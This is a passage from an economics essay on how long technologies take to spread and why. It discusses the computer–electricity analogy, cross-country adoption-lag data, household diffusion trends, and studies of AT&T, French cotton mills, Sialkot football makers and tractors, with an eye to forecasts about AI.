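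Evidence from individual industries counts against that reading. An industry's computer capital helped to predict changes in its productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. Industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the following years, which points to cost cutting. Oliner and colleagues thought these gains were probably one-off and possibly reversible. Official statistics also mostly left out firms' spending on intangible assets, such as new procedures and product designs. When Oliner and colleagues included this spending, growth was higher than the published figures for 1995–2000 and lower for the years after 2000. They therefore suggested that an explanation based on a general-purpose technology might apply to the whole decade since 1995, not only to the years after 2000.

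The surge was fading by 2007. Economists now usually date its end to about 2004, but the end was hard to see at the time. Oliner and colleagues noted that growth had "slowed considerably" but still estimated a future trend of about 2.25% a year, with a wide range of 1.25% to 3.25%. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected about 2.5% a year for the next decade. These researchers had studied the boom most closely and expected only a small slowdown, but actual growth fell well short of both central estimates and most of the surge disappeared.

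### What firms had to buy besides computers

National totals combine all firms, so they cannot show whether reorganisation made computers profitable, but comparisons between firms can come closer. In the mid-1990s Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and others studied large corporations and found that those with more computers had much higher revenue for the same inputs. Taken literally, the estimates implied that computers earned far more than other kinds of capital. This was a new puzzle, because firms that could earn so much from computers should have bought more of them.

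David, who reviews these studies, thinks part of the excess return was only apparent, because computers lose value so quickly that they need a high gross return just to match other assets. Firms that used computers heavily also tended to hire more educated workers, run their own training and reorganise. Once Brynjolfsson, Hitt and their colleagues allowed for these differences, computers no longer seemed to earn much more than other capital. In French manufacturing, Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse found that allowing for the quality of the workforce was enough to remove any statistically significant excess.

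Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computers and $3 million on training and new procedures, and earns 20% a year on the total, or $800,000. A researcher who can see only the spending on computers will divide $800,000 by $1 million and report a return of 80%, while one who can see all the spending will report 20%. A competitor that buys the computers but skips the rest may earn very little, and its manager could reasonably conclude that computers are a poor investment.

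These studies are the best evidence for David's mechanism because they examine the complementary investment itself. They also suggest why productivity statistics look poor in a technology's early years. The $3 million counts as a cost, but the national accounts do not record the new procedures as output. Economists later formalised this idea as the productivity J-curve.

The evidence has limits. Good management may explain why some firms buy more computers, train more people and earn more money. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what the economy gains. Triplett mentions research on the stock market which concluded that better information mainly changed who made the profits. And a comparison of firms at one time can show that computers need complements, but not how long an economy takes to acquire them.

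David thought the office of the 1990s resembled a factory with group drive, where owners had added motors but kept the shafts. Companies had added personal computers but still kept their important records on mainframes, large central machines, and many employees used the new computers as little more than screens for the old ones. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Writing in January 2000, David expected larger gains from networks, the internet and specialised devices, which would force companies to redesign the flow of work.

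### Whether computers repeated electricity's delay for the same reasons

Triplett rejected the comparison itself, mainly because of prices. He estimated that the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, or roughly 16% a year on average. The price of electricity fell far more slowly, and only from its fourth decade. He thought the two technologies therefore spread in opposite ways. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water remained cheaper, so electric power spread first to places and uses that water could not serve. Computers began by replacing older technology. Desk calculators and punched-card sorters disappeared because computing soon became so cheap that there was no reason to keep them.

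This made him pessimistic about the future. He argued that people computerise their most valuable tasks first and add less valuable ones as the price falls, so there was no reason to expect a great payoff later. As a graduate student he had carried his cards to the computer centre and waited to use the machine, but by 1998 he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it.

David replied that Triplett should have measured what useful computer services cost businesses, because much of the extra computing power went to larger operating systems and features that nobody used. Sichel's estimates, which cover software as well as hardware, show that cost falling by 7.9% a year in 1987–93. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, but then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David's more basic objection was that both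 transitions depended less on price than on how easily people could change everything around the new technology.

David's figures narrow the gap, but Triplett is still right that computers mostly lacked one cause of electricity's delay. Factory owners had kept their engines and shafts because they still worked, but hardly anyone kept an old calculating machine for that reason. The nearest equivalent was old software, which, as David notes, companies ran on mainframes for decades without rewriting it for faster machines. So computer users were also held back by something like an installed base, but it consisted of programs and habits rather than buildings.

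### David's comparison judged as a forecast

Pethokoukis gives the popular view that the 1990s boom made David look "prescient", but David claimed less. In 2000 he wrote that his comparison had been a fair way to suggest, in 1989 and 1990, that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but that it had not implied that a productivity surge must come or predicted how fast computers would spread. He did expect productivity to recover if firms and governments coordinated new technology with training and reorganisation, but he thought no market mechanism guaranteed it.

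If David was only recommending patience, almost nothing could have proved him wrong, so it is more useful to take his comparison literally. The gains from electricity came about forty years after the first central power station. David's alignment of dates suggests counting forty years from the microprocessor, which would put the start of the computer boom around 2010. The boom actually began about fifteen years earlier and was over by 2010. Counting from the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s, gives a date in the early 1990s, which is close. Both starting dates are reasonable, and a forecaster in 1990 had no way to know which to use.

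A second check uses the extent of diffusion instead of the calendar. David argued that a technology which cuts costs will do most for productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. To see why, suppose the old method costs 100 per unit and the new one 60, so that when a fraction *F* of production has switched, the average cost is 100 − 40*F*. Costs then fall at the rate

40 × (d*F*/d*t*) / (100 − 40*F*)

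On an S-curve, d*F*/d*t* is greatest when *F* is 50%. But the denominator is still shrinking then, so the rate peaks a little later, in this example when *F* is about 56%. American factories passed 50% around 1919, just before their productivity surged.

For computers, David used their share of the services that firms get from all durable equipment.

| Year | 1979 | 1985 | 1990 | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
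| Computers' share | 0.56% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 18.4% | just under 38% (extrapolated) |

On this path the share was a little under 30% when productivity accelerated in 1995, and it would have reached half around 1999. The boom therefore began too early to fit the rule, although the further acceleration after 2000 came at about the right time. But after 2000 an industry's computers no longer helped to predict its productivity gains, which weakens the comparison.

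David did find one striking match in growth rates. The capacity of motors that drove machinery on the factory floor, relative to all mechanical drive, grew by 26.2% a year in 1899–1914, and the computer share in the table grew by 26.4% a year in 1979–97. He warned that such resemblances are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause. Anyone free to choose the measure and the years will probably find a match somewhere. On a simpler measure, computers spread faster, taking 18 years to go from about 0.5% to 38%, whereas electric power in factories took 25.

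The national figures do little to favour David over his rivals. Someone who agreed with Triplett and with Oliner and Sichel that computers had been too small a part of the capital stock would also have expected more growth once firms owned many more of them, even without reorganisation. The firm studies give David more support, but only for his claim that computers need complementary investment, and they do not establish a timetable.

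The productivity boom from computers was also short, lasting about ten years. At first it raised annual American productivity growth by roughly one percentage point. The 1920s surge David described was about five points, but only in manufacturing, so the sizes are hard to compare. Nobody could have predicted from the history of electricity that the computer boom would be this brief, and David did not try to predict its length.

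For the normal-technology view, the most useful lesson from computing is that weak productivity figures in a technology's first decades are poor evidence about its eventual importance. Computers also took decades to produce a visible gain from either starting date, which favours slow diffusion over fast. But much of that time passed while computers were expensive, limited and few, and another part while companies learned to work with them. The electricity comparison concerns only the time spent learning. A third technology that reached its users already cheap and capable would skip the years that computers spent becoming so, but the history of computing gives no good estimate of how long the learning would then take, because good, cheap computers were not available from the start.

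## Data on how long many technologies took to spread

Electricity and the computer became famous among economists partly because their payoff came late, so they may not be typical. To find out how long technologies usually take to spread, researchers need to apply one method to many of them. Much of the evidence comes from the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors, who collected two centuries of data on technology use around the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

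The 45-year average covers the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and leaves out most of the time it then took to spread through that country's economy. It is therefore less direct support for the normal-technology view than it appears.

### How to date an arrival

Comin and Hobijn inferred when countries adopted a technology from the growth of quantities such as steamship tonnage, the number of cars and the output of power stations. They used these quantities because governments have long counted them, whereas surveys of the share of firms or households using a technology exist for only a few technologies and countries.

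They treat a technology as a series of improved versions. Soon after a country starts to use the technology, each new version adds a lot to the small range already in use, so use grows quickly. Later versions add proportionally less, and growth settles down to a steady trend. If a country's growth is still slowing sharply, it probably adopted the technology recently. Slightly simplified, their equation is

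log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*) + terms for the size and income of the economy

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The lag is *T* minus the year of invention. Comin and Hobijn estimate *b* and *c* from American data and apply them to every other country, while *a* and *T* differ by country. The slope of ln(*t* − *T*) is 1/(*t* − *T*), so this term adds six times as much growth in a country that adopted ten years ago as in one that adopted sixty years ago. A country that uses twice as much of the technology has a higher *a* but a curve with the same bend, so the amount of use does not affect the estimated date.

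Comin and Hobijn measure adoption lags for steam and motor ships from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. They estimate that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, which gives lags of 25 to 171 years.

In a 2008 draft of the paper, the model gave usable results for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, so the average lag of 47 years describes only about two thirds of them. In most of the other cases, the model implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn attribute the failures to noisy data, upheavals such as civil wars, and records that begin long after adoption.

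Even among those cases, the average is a poor guide to any one technology. The median lag in the draft was 35 years and the standard deviation was 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries accounted for 18%.

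A country's adoption lags can also shrink greatly within a few generations. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but by the mid-twentieth century it adopted a new steelmaking process five years ahead of other rich countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but they adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries.

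The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world, so a worldwide average overstates how long a technology takes to arrive in the countries that invent it. This matters for AI because the normal-technology view is mainly about what happens after a technology arrives.

### The fall in lags

Comin and Hobijn also found that technologies invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years faster on average. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before digital technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with an average lag of 41 years. A selection of its estimates shows the variation.

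| Technology | Year counted from | Average lag (years) | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 | 37 to 120 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 62 to 69 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 | 7 to 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
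| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The negative number is an estimation error, since no country can adopt a technology before it exists.

It is tempting to extend the trend to a technology invented in 2022, but the answer depends heavily on the shape of the line. Comin and Hobijn's straight line loses 4.3 years per decade. Starting from the personal computer's 14 years, it gives 14 − 0.43 × 49 ≈ −7 years, which is impossible. Fink and colleagues assume instead that lags fall by a constant percentage:

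ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

This gives a lag of about 8 years for 2022. The separate line for inventions before 1990 gives about 11 years, and the one for later inventions gives about a year and a half. The steep fall in the later line comes from only three technologies, all successive generations of mobile network. Lags have clearly fallen, but these lines do not show how long the next one will be.

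### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, explain why poor countries have often not caught up with rich ones even though newer technologies arrive almost everywhere within a few years. They studied 25 technologies and estimated how late each country's diffusion curve started and how high it ran. They use the height, after allowing for income, to measure how intensively a country used the technology.

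Lags in advanced and developing economies have converged. In Fink and colleagues' later data, the fitted lines give a lag of about 26 years in advanced economies and 44 in developing ones for an invention of 1882, and about 14 years in both for an invention of 1973.

On average, countries outside the West used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries, and the gap was wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. Between 1820 and 2000, the average income of Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times that of other countries. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technology spread account for about three quarters of this increase. Late arrival of technologies mattered most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use mattered most in the twentieth.

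An earlier study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), seems to conflict with this. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both findings can be true if countries catch up on each technology over time but the final gap is larger for newer technologies. The study also found that diffusion does not follow the logistic S-curve once the measure includes how much each user uses the technology.

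Fink and colleagues think digital technology may be reversing the divergence, but their evidence mostly shows that networks now reach people quickly. They estimate that intensity in developing economies is 98% of the advanced level for 3G and 135% for 4G. Their data for 2G, 3G and 4G, however, count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For mobile phones and the internet, where the data count users, the figures are about 43% and 44%.

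Technologies also spread unevenly within countries. According to Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by the AI company Anthropic, electricity reached American farm households more than thirty years after it reached cities. They write that early adoption is concentrated in a few regions and, citing research by Kalyani, Bloom and others, that firms tend to use a new technology for a narrow set of tasks before they find more general uses for it.

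For the normal-technology view, the distinction between when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively people there use it is more useful than the average lag. It shows that a technology can arrive quickly and still be little used decades later.

### American households

A chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig shows the share of US households that owned or used various goods over the twentieth century, from electricity and the telephone to the microwave and the internet. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used this chart to work out how long each good took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, then fitted a line to the times for each level.

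On the fitted line, the time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. These times start when the first households get the good, which is roughly when Comin and Hobijn's lags end, so a technology's path from invention to most homes includes both periods.

Extending the four lines to a product launched in 2022 gives the following forecast.

| Share of households | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
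|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years after launch | 8 | 10.5 | 12 | 13 |
| Year reached | 2030 | 2032–33 | 2034 | 2035 |

Reaching 10% of households takes eight of the thirteen years, and going from 10% to 70% takes the other five. On a logistic S-curve, this second rise corresponds to a speed *k* of about 0.6, three times the value in the example in the first section.

All of the acceleration is in the later part of the adoption curve. Epoch AI's trend line for the time taken to reach 10% adoption rises slightly, but is flat when the sample includes goods that never reached 70%. Epoch AI rightly puts little weight on the rise because the sample is small. There is no sign that products now find their first users faster, only that the rest of the population follows sooner. ChatGPT is an exception, since Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using it weekly in just under two years.

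These trends cannot both continue for long. If the time to reach 70% of households keeps falling by 23 years per century while the time to reach 10% stays the same, the five-year gap between them will close in about 22 years. Products launched after that would have to reach 70% of households before 10%, which is impossible.

### Which technologies get counted

Epoch AI used only goods that reached 70% of households, and Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. These samples show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how often promising ones stall or stay in a niche. Epoch AI gives the waffle iron as an example of a product that not everyone owns.

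Leaving out failures can also make diffusion seem to be speeding up when it is not. Suppose half of all successful goods take 15 years to reach 70% of households, the other half take 40, and this never changes. The data stop in 2005. Goods launched before 1965 have all had time to reach 70%, so their average is 27.5 years. Among goods launched between 1965 and 1990, only the fast ones have reached 70%, so their average is 15 years. A line through these points would slope downwards, so diffusion would appear to have sped up.

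Epoch AI acknowledges the selection but thinks it does not substantially change the conclusions. In one case the selection had the opposite effect, because Epoch AI had to drop the internet, which spread quickly but had not reached 70% by 2005, when the data end.

Comin and Hobijn's data have a similar limit. Their records stop in 2003, so the longest possible lag is 20 years for the internet, which they date from 1983, but more than 200 years for steamships. This cutoff probably exaggerates the recent fall in lags. It cannot explain much of the earlier fall, from more than a century for steamships to about 40 years for cars, because countries had more than a century to adopt cars before the records ended.

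Household goods are also a doubtful guide to technologies that firms use in production. A family can cook with a microwave the day they buy it, but a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to replace the building. Household data also count a home with a single light bulb as electrified, so they measure how many homes have a technology but not how much they use it. Epoch AI concedes that notable consumer electronics may not be the best comparison for ChatGPT.

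Fink and colleagues' sample includes production technologies, but few recent ones. Its technologies from after 1980 are all communications networks, and they have the shortest lags. The newest production technologies in the sample have lags of 14 years (oxygen steelmaking), 23 years (wind power) and 56 years (solar power). Three cases are too few to show a trend, but they do not suggest that production technologies now spread within a few years.

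### Where the count begins

The lags for solar and wind power also depend on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory device, the silicon solar cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, but they date wind power from a working power plant, a reliable multi-megawatt turbine that opened in Denmark in 1978. Solar power's lag is 33 years longer, and 24 of those years come from the difference in starting dates. Adding the lags to the starting dates puts the average arrival of solar in 2010 and of wind in 2001, only nine years apart.

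According to Appel and colleagues, it took about 20 years from the first mass-market personal computer in 1981 for most American homes to have one.

| Start of the count | Year | Years until most American homes had a computer |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial computers | early 1950s | about 50 |
| First computer based on a microprocessor | 1973 | about 28 |
| First mass-market personal computer | 1981 | about 20 |

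All three starting points are defensible, so someone can make diffusion look slow by counting from the first commercial computers, or fast by counting from the mass-market model. The video recorder is a more extreme case. A blog post, *diffusion of new technologies* (2011), dates the recorder's invention to 1952 and notes that few people adopted it until the late 1970s. Counting from the invention rather than from the start of its popularity adds more than two decades of very little adoption.

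Epoch AI considers measuring AI's diffusion from the first language models, which would give a period of several decades, but rejects this because models before about 2020 were much less useful. It adds that counting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would lengthen its estimate by only two years. Excluding the early models is reasonable for measuring how quickly people take up a useful product. But it makes comparisons with older technologies harder, because the lags for electric motors and computers usually include the years of improvement. Most technologies will seem to spread quickly if researchers start counting only once the technology is good enough.

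### "Decades" and "ever faster"

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite these data accurately. Proponents of the normal-technology view can point out that the average lag is more than forty years, and that even the personal computer took twenty years after its mass-market launch to reach most American homes. Critics can reply that lags have been falling for two centuries and that households now adopt successful goods more than twice as fast as in 1900.

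The two claims are compatible, because a delay can fall from 40 years to 17 and still be long. The disagreement is about whether AI will follow the average, the trend or neither, and the answer depends on which past technologies AI resembles. The average weights steamships and railways heavily, and these needed ports, track and heavy equipment in every country. The steepest part of the trend comes from mobile networks and the internet, which people could use without reorganising their work.

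The period that matters most to the normal-technology view is when firms change how they work. Comin and Hobijn's lags end before most of that change begins, and Epoch AI's household data do not cover firms. Intensity of use comes closer, but Comin and Mestieri use it to compare countries, so it does not show how many years firms in a leading economy need to reorganise.

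## Studies that isolate the causes of delay

The length of a delay is poor evidence about its cause. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2016) cites a study by Edwin Mansfield, which found that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens, although all of them eventually did. Some firms may have been waiting for their old ovens to wear out, some for a lower price, and some for managers and workers to agree on new procedures, and any of these causes would produce the same slow adoption.

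To separate these causes, researchers need comparisons in which one cause varies while the others stay much the same. Economists have found or created a few. Telling the causes apart matters for the normal-technology view because only some of them disappear once a technology is good or cheap enough.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce of AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. They connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards, a task called call switching. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

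Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T because it lacked the usual reasons for delay. The company had plenty of capital, had followed automatic switching for years, and made its own equipment, so lack of money, ignorance, or a dispute with a supplier cannot explain why it waited.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T was slow to start because so much of its business depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. To replace them, the company needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings, along with regulators' approval for new prices. It also had to teach customers to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't enter on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside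 the numbers so that people could dial the first three letters of the name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without the letters.

They also built a model of the problem. In simplified notation, the running cost of one activity, such as billing, is

*g* = 1 − ½*α*(*x* + *y*) − *βm*

Here *x* is 1 if the firm automates switching and 0 if it does not, and *y* is 1 if the firm automates the activity's own task and 0 if it does not. *m* is 1 if the firm does both tasks by machine or both by hand. *α* is the saving from automating both tasks, and *β* is the saving from using matching methods. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15.

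| What the firm automates | Running cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Switching only | 0.90 |
| Switching and the activity's own task | 0.65 |

Whenever *β* is greater than half of *α*, automating switching alone raises running costs, so the firm would not do it even if the machine were free. It must either convert every activity, paying for new equipment in each, or convert none. Full conversion is still worthwhile if the machine is productive enough. Interdependence therefore raises how productive a new technology must be before the firm adopts it, but does not block adoption permanently. The model treats conversion as an expense, so it cannot explain how many years the work takes.

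To see whether switching to dial service affected other jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched, and matched these dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. Among cities of up to 100,000 people, they compared the 261 that switched during this period with those that did not. The switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%. Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians.

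This is good evidence that automating one task changed many others. It is weaker evidence that those changes caused the thirty-year wait, because the census comparison covers only the period after it. For the earlier period, Feigenbaum and Gross rely on company records, which also support a simpler explanation, that the machines were not yet good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators did. The machines took another decade or so to match operators' speed and accuracy. Some of the wait was therefore due to ordinary engineering, and the records do not allow a clean separation between that delay and any caused by the need to change other tasks.

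Some technologies require fewer other changes. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that washing machines replaced hand laundering without affecting anything else, whereas shops that adopted bar-code scanners in the 1970s also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who would print the codes. On their account, long delays are likely where tasks interact, even if the technology does only one narrow job.

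### Knowledge that nobody has yet

AT&T could work out its new arrangements inside one company, but the first owners of French cotton mills had no established way to lay out or manage a factory and nobody to copy. Spinners had worked at home until British inventors developed machines in the 1760s and 1770s that could spin many threads at once. These machines needed water power and close supervision, so their owners had to build factories and move workers into them.

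*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares cotton spinning with metallurgy and paper milling, two other French industries that adopted new British methods in the early nineteenth century. Unlike cotton spinning, metallurgy and paper milling had been done in centralised plants for centuries, so owners could fit the new equipment into existing buildings. If cotton mills developed differently, the need to reorganise production is a likely reason. The French state surveyed all three industries around 1800 and again in the 1840s.

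| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Estimated growth in output per worker by the 1840s | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| Plants that survived to the 1840s | 5% | 38% | 12% |

Cotton's productivity growth came mainly from the disappearance of bad mills. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By the 1840s the ratio was 3.2. In the other two industries, good and bad plants improved by similar amounts. Most of the poor cotton mills closed without catching up, and new owners built better ones.

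Juhász and colleagues also examined what the owners were learning. In 1806 the newer half of the mills, which were at most about three years old, were 58% more productive than the older half, and the gap remained after allowing for the type of machine. If the hard part had been running the machines, the older mills would have done better because their workers had more practice. The gap suggests that later owners had learned from earlier mistakes. The floor plans of 59 mills support this explanation. Mills founded before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square, while later ones mostly had about three storeys and were about half as wide as they were long.

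The floor plans come mainly from larger mills whose records survived, and the first surveys took place in different years of revolution and war. Juhász and colleagues found the same pattern within individual regions, which makes local wartime shocks an unlikely explanation. A more important limitation here is that these owners had already adopted the machines, so the study explains why the payoff was small at first but not why anybody adopted late.

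Even so, the study isolates a cause of delay that a better machine would not have removed. Owners with a faster spinning machine would still have had to learn how to lay out a mill, and an owner who built the wrong mill could not easily rebuild it. The business historian Sidney Pollard, whom Juhász and colleagues cite, judged that British mill owners had largely worked out the layout by about 1830, some sixty years after the first machines.

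### People who would lose by the change

Most football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, ignored a better tool even though using it required almost no change, far less than telephone companies and cotton mills had to make. About 135 firms in Sialkot make some 30 million balls a year. According to the 2014 draft by Atkin and colleagues, the median firm has 16 employees, there are no unions, and the firms sell almost everything abroad in markets that seem fairly competitive. Organised labour and a lack of competition are therefore unlikely causes of the delay.

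Workers use a metal die to stamp a soccer ball's 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons out of sheets of artificial leather. Atkin and colleagues designed a die that fits more pentagons on a sheet. They estimate that it cuts material costs per pentagon by 6.76% and total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random, $300 in cash (the value of the die) to another 18, and nothing to 79. They expected the 35 to use it quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm that had received nothing had also adopted it. It was one of the largest in the city and had bought 40 dies in 15 separate orders, so the die evidently worked.

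When Atkin and colleagues asked the other firms why they had not used it, the most common answer was that their workers resisted. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters a fixed amount per piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so their pay fell, and the owner kept the savings on material. For example, a cutter who earns $150 a month and works 10% more slowly in the first month loses $15, which gives him a reason to tell the owner that the die is no good. The large firm that kept buying dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

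Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment in September 2013. They randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups, and reminded all of them of its benefits. At each firm in one group, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The two payments totaled less than the $413 a month that the die would save the median firm.

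Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of the 13 that received the offer adopted it within six months, and none of the 13 others did, though one of them adopted it later. If the offer had made no difference, the probability that all five adopters would fall in the group that received it is

C(13, 5) / C(26, 5) = 1,287 / 65,780 ≈ 2%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms from *n*. The effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain with so few firms. Five of the 13 firms turned down the offer.

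Every firm received a reminder, so it is less likely that the offer worked only by drawing attention to the die. Atkin and colleagues also argue that the payments did more than subsidise the cost of switching, because a subsidy alone could not explain both the low initial use and the size of the later increase. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, reports that the researchers found no link between adoption and the skill of workers or managers, firm size or ball quality. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the explanation to owners, because the same firms received both.

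It is also unclear why the owners did not change how they paid people. They may not have thought of it, or they may have expected the trouble to cost more than a tool of doubtful value would save. If the second explanation is right, an owner who would not change his workers' pay to save 1% of costs might well do so to save 20%. Conflicts of this kind can delay small improvements for a long time, but may delay large ones less. A better die would have solved the problem entirely only if it had also been as fast to use as the old one from the start.

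### Technologies that do not yet pay

Often a technology spread slowly because it was not yet worth adopting, whereas all these explanations assume that it was. Hybrid seed corn is the classic example. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-curve to its spread in each American state and in 1957 explained the differences mainly by profit. Seed companies first developed varieties for the regions where they could sell the most, and farmers switched faster where the seed raised yields more. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the seed required no great changes in farming and spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions. They say vaccines and antibiotics also spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century, without large changes in medical practice.

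Economists who cite hybrid corn as a fast case of diffusion usually cite the tractor as a slow one. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) dates the tractor to 1892, reports that only 4% of American farms had one by 1920, and calls the gap a "diffusion deficit". On this reading, farmers took decades to adopt a superior machine that was already available.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, deny that there was a deficit. They use a standard model of economic growth in which farmers know what a tractor can do, can buy one whenever they like, and choose whichever method costs less. The model reproduces the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960, which Manuelli and Seshadri attribute to two main causes. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, so early ones were much worse than later ones. Horses also needed a lot of human labour, which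 was cheap until farm wages rose. The working-paper version also lists the price of horses and mules among the driving forces.

As a made-up example, suppose a season's work on a farm takes 100 hours with horses, which cost $60 to keep, and 40 hours with a tractor, which costs $100 to own and run.

| Hourly wage | Cost with horses | Cost with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $90 | $112 |
| $0.50 | $110 | $120 |
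| $0.80 | $140 | $132 |

The farmer should switch when the wage passes about 67 cents. If a better tractor does the same work for $70 instead of $100, the threshold falls to about 17 cents. Adoption could still take fifty years if wages rise and tractors improve slowly, even though no farmer in this example is ignorant, stubborn or short of credit.

If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, much of the historical record is weaker evidence for the normal-technology view than it looks. Comin and Hobijn's average lags include all the years in which it was sensible not to buy. A future technology that improved faster, or replaced more expensive labour, would spread faster without institutions having to change first. The same explanation fits the factory owners who kept their steam engines and some of AT&T's delay.

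By the 1920s AT&T had working machines and a standard procedure for installing them, but it still needed more than fifty years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this mainly to the size of local markets. An exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which passes a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of service per possible connection is *c* with operators and *c*′ with machines, automation saves about (*c* − *c*′)*Q*²/2. For equipment with a fixed cost of *F*, it pays when

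*Q* > √(2*F* / (*c* − *c*′))

Automating an exchange ten times as large saves a hundred times as much, so if the equipment costs a quarter as much, it pays for itself in exchanges half the size. By 1940 service was at least partly automatic in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, so small exchanges made up a large part of the network.

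Size and timing match closely, with exceptions. Some independent telephone companies bought Strowger's machines early, especially for small rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T was also a monopoly, so it may have had little pressure to automate quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so this comparison cannot show how quickly competing companies would have automated.

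The tractor model has a similar weakness. It fits the data without including obstacles, which shows that obstacles are not needed to explain the delay, but not that there were none. It also takes the improvement of tractors as given. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) finds that early tractors had far fewer uses than today's, which farmers use for almost every crop and field job. If manufacturers learned what to improve partly from the farmers who bought the early models, then slow adoption was one cause of slow improvement, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue about self-driving cars. Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation would still hold for each farmer, but it would not explain the overall pace of adoption.

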